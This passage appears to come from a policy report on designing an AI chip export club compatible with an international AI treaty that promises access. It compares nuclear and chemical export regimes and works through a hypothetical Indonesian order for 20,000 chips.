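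The State Department responded that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Washington's reported plan to tell partner countries that they can't belong to "duplicative initiatives" makes that harder to believe. The plan, which China's foreign ministry criticised in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), concerns the 35 signatories of a June statement on AI opportunity. It could force some governments to choose between the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and, according to the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), to Pax Silica.

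China's offer to developing countries has little to do with chips. In July President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). These may well be useful, but they wouldn't let Kenya train its own large model.

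Chinese statements are weak evidence of what other developing countries think, because China is the main target of the American controls. At the Barbados summit, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said, according to Xinhua, that all countries should be able to develop AI themselves and decide how to use it. She was asking for more than access to finished products, and a country can't build large AI models without access to chips.

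## Designing an AI compute supplier club to fit a treaty that promises benefits

If states sign an AI treaty that promises a share of the benefits, exporters will probably already have chip controls, and the treaty and the controls will have to be compatible. The older clubs offer useful guidance because many of the disputes over nuclear and chemical exports stem from questions that treaty negotiators left open. Published proposals for AI treaties detail who may receive chips but provide less for buyers whose orders are refused, so rules on reasons for refusal, appeals and expiry dates have to come mostly from the older clubs' record.

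### A supply clause

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a sale only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. An AI treaty could similarly bar parties from supplying listed chips unless the data centre that will house them is open to verification.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a stricter "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield presents this as the counterpart of Article III, but it is closer to the full-scope rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted in 1992, because it requires compliance from the whole country, not just at the destination of the goods.

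Suppose Indonesia has opened nine of its ten large data centres to inspectors and orders chips for one of the nine. A clause modelled on Article III.2 would allow the sale, while Belfield's rule would block it until the tenth centre opened. The country-wide condition is probably better for safety, since new chips in an inspected data centre can free older chips for use in the closed one. But negotiators who want that condition should write it into the treaty. The NPT's parties did not endorse full-scope safeguards until 25 years after their treaty entered into force, and then only as a policy.

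*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, has the most detailed supply rules. A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, on 14 days' notice. Sales between parties would have a "presumption of approval" and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. The presumption of approval wouldn't oblige a company to sell, but it would be more useful to a buyer inside the treaty than the access clauses of the three weapons treaties, because anyone who wanted to stop a sale would have to justify it.

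No such presumption would apply to chipmaking machines. Each transfer would need the consent of an Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might build up production and then leave the treaty. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. As drafted, the rule would let either country block transfers to the other. China, for example, could block the shipment of a Dutch lithography machine to a factory in Arizona.

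### Who may change the list

The Zangger Committee's members amend their trigger list by consensus among themselves, which is one reason it is still unclear whether the list binds anyone else. A treaty body would give an AI chip list a stronger legal basis but might be too slow.

The institute's draft allows quick changes by letting the head of the technical body adjust some limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. But a council of two would represent far fewer states than the fifteen that founded the Zangger Committee. Indonesia would have to apply a treaty body's list without having had a vote on it.

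One solution, which goes beyond the published proposals, would be for engineers from the supplier states to draft changes to the list, which they could apply provisionally. A body elected by all parties would then confirm or reject each change within six months. This body shouldn't need consensus, because a single government could then keep every new chip off the list. Nor should it decide by simple majority, because buyers would far outnumber sellers and might vote to remove whatever they wanted to buy. Requiring a majority of buyers and a majority of sellers would protect both groups, though it would cause some deadlocks.

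### Design or performance

The NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" works fairly well for centrifuges, because few people need them for anything but enriching uranium. It would work badly for chips, because graphics processors began as hardware for games, and a manufacturer could describe much the same product as a chip for AI, graphics or scientific computing.

American rules therefore rely on performance, and the institute's draft ends up doing so too. It defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but extends the definition to other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Their draft mainly regulates chips by their combined power in one place or network, with a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The trigger list treats heavy water similarly, covering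 it only above a certain quantity.

A numerical limit is easy for a customs officer to apply, but a manufacturer can design around it, as Nvidia did in 2022. It also goes out of date. As chips improve, a fixed limit for each chip will start to catch ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs, so limits on total computing power have to fall. Reviewers might therefore have to release some individual chips from control and tighten the limit on large groups of chips at the same meeting.

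The Zangger Committee has made about a dozen main changes to its list in half a century. That pace would be much too slow for chips, which manufacturers replace every year or two. The US Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used. A compulsory annual review seems about right, with an emergency procedure like the institute's for surprises.

### Which controls the treaty allows

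The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids trade restrictions that are "incompatible" with its obligations but does not say which ones are, and governments have argued about the word since 1992. An AI treaty could list the controls it permits, such as checking the buyer and the site, requiring protection against theft and forbidding resale without consent. It could also rule out refusals to supply that merely protect a commercial lead. That clause would conflict with the San Francisco Declaration, whose definition of sensitive technologies includes those that pose economic risks.

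The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) offers a partial precedent for letting international bodies decide whether a country is in good standing. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), the special terms for enrichment plants must be consistent with Article IV of the NPT and "may not abrogate the rights" of states that meet certain criteria. A buyer fails one of these criteria if International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff have reported it for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement and the report is still before the agency's Board of Governors. The Board or the Security Council can later clear the buyer.

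But the same guidelines let each supplier add its own conditions. They also forbid any transfer unless the supplier is satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, "notwithstanding" everything else in the text. The supplier's judgement therefore overrides the buyer's rights. An AI treaty designed to deliver the access it promises would let a supplier's doubts delay a sale to a member in good standing, but not stop it indefinitely.

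### An expiry date

In 1992 the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls, but they set no date or criteria and named no outside judge. The NSG does slightly better by reviewing its enrichment rules every five years, but the suppliers still judge the rules themselves, and the rules stay in force whatever the suppliers conclude.

A better pledge might apply to one buyer country at a time. Three years after a country joined the treaty, inspectors would report whether they could account for nearly all the listed chips it had imported. If they could, and the treaty's elected body agreed, suppliers would stop requiring licences for that country and would only notify the inspectors of each shipment. A country that failed could try again a year later.

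The negotiators would also have to decide what happens if the elected body can't agree. If controls continue until everyone agrees to end them, one exporter can keep them in place forever. But if renewing them requires a unanimous vote, a buyer that is cheating can escape them by voting no. A two-thirds vote would avoid both outcomes.

Exporters may not accept any of this. In 1997 the US Senate made the survival of the Australia Group's controls a condition of joining the CWC, and it could make a similar demand about chips. Letting the controls expire country by country has the best chance of overcoming such objections, because exports to a country that the inspectors distrusted would still need a licence.

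### Reasons and an appeal

A supplier that refused a sale to a treaty member could be required to give that member's government written reasons within 30 days. Most importantly, it would state whether its doubt concerns the company or the government. If the doubt concerns the company, the buyer may be able to solve the problem by finding another operator for the data centre. If it concerns the government, the supplier should have to request an inspection within a fixed time or drop the objection, a requirement the CWC does not have.

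Existing proposals cover parts of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have exporters share information about denied licences with each other, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do, but the buyer needs that information too. Under the institute's draft, a government that receives a complaint about its conduct must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the CWC allows. An unresolved complaint goes to the Executive Council. But if Indonesia complained about an American refusal, the council could not act without American consent.

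An independent panel would be fairer. Its members could hold security clearances, so a supplier could show them intelligence it would not show the buyer. They would need the power to declare a refusal unjustified, but probably not the power to order a sale, since few governments would let foreigners issue their export licences.

### Chips, hosted compute or access to models

A promise of benefits is worth less if the supplier can take them back at will. But a supplier will hesitate to hand over anything the recipient could keep after breaking the treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) recognises both problems and concludes that benefits must empower recipients and still be robust to their defection. O'Keefe would let recipients choose among several forms of help and take part in writing the terms from the start.

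| Benefit | What the supplier can withdraw later | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the recipient | New chips, spare parts and software updates | The chips it has, which stay competitive for a few years |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | All further use, at once | Models and data it has already copied home |
| Access to a model on foreign servers | All further use, at once | The answers it has received |
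| A model with downloadable weights | Only later versions | The model, if it has chips to run it |

A treaty that promised only "access" would let suppliers offer whichever benefit was easiest to withdraw. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says severe restrictions on access to models would likely make countries more dependent on foreign cloud services and shift demand to suppliers outside Western rules.

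Suppliers could address their worry about shipped chips in several ways. Under the NSG's guidelines, a buyer should let the supplier take the goods back if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer rejects other checks. Chips are far easier to return than a reactor but also easier to hide. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed electronic permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would run a protected model for a user in a less trusted country, privately and without letting anyone copy it.

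A remote switch would make shipped chips almost as easy to withdraw as hosted ones, so the buyer would lose much of the independence it had paid for. The treaty could reduce that problem by requiring two electronic signatures to switch chips off, one from the supplier and one from the inspectors. This extends Belfield's idea that several parties might jointly approve a large training run. The scheme would need tamper-resistant hardware, which Scher and colleagues think could take another two to five years to develop.

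### An order for 20,000 chips

Suppose an AI treaty that promises access is in force, and Indonesia is a member in good standing. It has declared all its large data centres, and inspectors have found nothing wrong. An Indonesian cloud company orders 20,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100, from an American firm.

At the 2025 prices in the institute's draft, the order would cost about $625 million. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, the chips could together exceed its limit for a prohibited training run in about 14 hours. The United States therefore has a serious reason to care about what the company does with them. It already requires a licence for such a sale without a treaty. In November 2026 it extended its licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison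 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

**Zangger-type rules** would allow the sale. The chips are on the list, so their sale requires verification, and the data centre already meets that requirement. The United States could still refuse as a matter of national policy, because a supply clause sets a minimum condition and doesn't oblige anyone to sell. Indonesia could then tell the other members that it had met the treaty's only condition of supply, and ask the United States to show how the refusal fits the promise of access. The complaint would be strong because the United States couldn't blame the club's rules.

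Under NSG-type rules, the result depends on whether suppliers treat a large data centre like a reactor or an enrichment plant. If they treat it like a reactor, Indonesia only needs to have all its large data centres under verification, which it does. An enrichment plant is probably the closer comparison, because the same equipment can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model. In that case, suppliers would exercise restraint and might ask for an agreement between the two governments, protection against theft, and a promise to follow the club's own rules.

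The United States could still refuse after Indonesia had met all these conditions. The NSG's guidelines advise particular restraint when more than one government has reported refusing dual-use sales to firms in the buyer's country, so past refusals to sell to unrelated Indonesian companies could count against this one. Indonesia could say that the inspectors had cleared it and that any government with doubts should request an inspection. Most members would probably sympathise, but the suppliers could reply that their club never claimed to carry out the treaty.

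Under an Australia Group-type licence, American officials would base their decision on this shipment. They would ask who owns the cloud company, who its customers are, and whether the site has enough electricity for 20,000 chips. If satisfied, they would probably approve the sale with a ban on resale, perhaps after a few months. Indonesia would have to wait despite its good standing. If officials refused because the company's director had once smuggled chips, Indonesia would have little reason to complain and could propose another operator. If they refused every Indonesian data centre, it could fairly say that they were judging the country while claiming to judge the shipment.

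The case is harder if the company plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using remote access to get round restrictions on shipments (BIS 2026).

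If China also belonged to the treaty and was in good standing, Zangger-type rules would give the United States no reason to object, because inspectors could see what the Chinese customer was doing. Under the other two sets of rules, the United States could refuse to supply Indonesia because of the Chinese customer, and Indonesia and China would then both have a complaint as treaty members.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture of the Zangger and Australia Group rules, though this judgement rests on one invented case. The treaty would decide which countries may receive chips, and exporters would check the company and the site. Restraint like that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would apply only if the treaty's elected body had voted for it.

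### Where the comparison with older weapons breaks down

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium" and also cites the Australia Group as a model. These comparisons lead to different rules, because enriched uranium has few uses and inspectors track it by the gram, while the Australia Group licenses goods that industry buys routinely.

Chips are much more like the Australia Group's goods in their uses. O'Keefe, who also draws on the nuclear comparison, accepts that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless applications than highly enriched uranium. Strict controls would therefore burden honest buyers more than nuclear controls ever have, and a treaty would need to promise more generous access to compensate.

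Verification is different too, because an inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but a chip looks the same after training a dangerous model as it did before. A data centre "open to verification" would therefore have to let inspectors check what its chips had been used for, as well as count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that today's export controls assume that someone can verify how a chip is used after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help to monitor future treaties.

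The small number of suppliers makes AI chips easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Buyers can't easily stockpile chips, because newer ones soon overtake them. A country that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to keep buying, whereas one that bought a reactor could run it for decades without its supplier's goodwill. A chip club would therefore be more powerful than the NSG has ever been, which makes written limits on its power more important.

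But that power covers only new sales. Millions of advanced chips are already in use, and not all of them can be traced to an owner through public records. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that concentrated production makes it feasible to track new chips, but that finding hidden ones gets much harder as the data centres get smaller. Suppliers can't search buildings in other countries, so they need a treaty that gives inspectors access.

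**China** would be both a target of the club and a supplier outside it. The nuclear exporters solved a milder version of this problem by bringing the Soviet Union and France into the NSG. But if China joined a chip club that worked by consensus, it could veto any control it disliked. The published proposals differ on whether to take that risk. O'Keefe would start with the United States and its democratic allies and leaves China's membership open. The institute's draft treaty can't work without China and gives it a veto from the first day. Belfield admits a chip agreement could increase tension with Beijing but argues it would at least offer China a way to buy advanced chips again.

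Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is less of a problem than it seems. It isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy the model across a border without shipping hardware. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models whose training had exceeded their proposed limit by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those with released weights, although chip controls could still prevent large modifications. The NPT's supply clause has a similar gap because it doesn't cover designs, but someone with a centrifuge drawing still has to build the machine, while a downloaded model runs on any sufficiently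 powerful computer. The United States created an export control category for model weights in January 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026.

A chip list would therefore control the training of new models much better than the spread of existing ones. This has an upside for a treaty that promises benefits, because freely released model weights are the one benefit that no supplier can take back, and a country with a modest number of chips can use them.

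### If the club comes first

The Australia Group began twelve years before the CWC entered into force, and by then its members were unwilling to give up their controls. A chip club could also start before its treaty. O'Keefe expects that "Chips for Peace" might initially resemble COCOM, the Western group that coordinated exports to communist countries during the Cold War.

Pax Silica may be an early version of such a club. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes a group that seems to select members for what they can contribute and is more inclined to make deals than earlier American initiatives. Another think-tank analysis, CEPA's *Pax Silica*, finds the group's entry criteria unclear and its commitments vague. Neither analysis suggests that the members are preparing for a treaty with most of the world.

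Once exporters can restrict chips by themselves, they have less reason to promise access in exchange for a treaty. They would still want inspections, which a club can't provide, but they might decide to manage without them. But Belfield and the institute's draft both rely on access to chips as the main reward for joining, and a treaty would have less to offer if anyone could buy chips freely. A club could therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate, if its members were willing to bargain over their controls.

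The founders could commit in their first agreement that, once a treaty with adequate inspections entered into force, the treaty's list and rules on refusals would replace the club's for sales to treaty members. Governments might break this promise, as the Australia Group's members in effect abandoned theirs. But it would at least include a date and a test, so everyone would know if governments had broken it.

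### The case for keeping the club separate

Some exporters would prefer a free-standing club even if a good treaty existed, and one argument for it is speed. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after the US government released it, and the period for comments began only then. A treaty body is unlikely to act that fast, though the institute's emergency procedure would come close. Speed is still the weakest of the arguments, because of that procedure and because a rule issued without warning can be a bad one.

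Secrecy is a much better reason for a club. Under the institute's draft, states would do most of the intelligence work, and the technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If American intelligence discovered that a company in Jakarta was a front for the Chinese army and reported this to the technical body, Beijing would read the report. So the Americans would probably keep quiet and refuse the company an export licence. A club of trusted governments would let them warn other exporters.

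Inspectors missed cheating in Iraq and Syria, so exporters also need protection against violations that inspections don't catch. Inspectors under an AI treaty would start with less experience and newer methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers shared export controls that would in effect require a licence from an international authority, and finds that these would be difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. If the treaty collapsed, club rules that depended on it would lose their legal basis when members needed them most.

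These are good reasons for exporters to keep a separate forum for sharing intelligence, and perhaps a power to stop a suspicious shipment at short notice. They don't justify a separate, permanent list for countries that the inspectors have cleared. A supplier that acted on secret evidence could have, say, six months to show it to the appeal panel or request an inspection. After that, the presumption in favour of the sale would apply again. Indonesia might still wait six months for its chips because of an accusation it never saw, but it would know the delay was limited.
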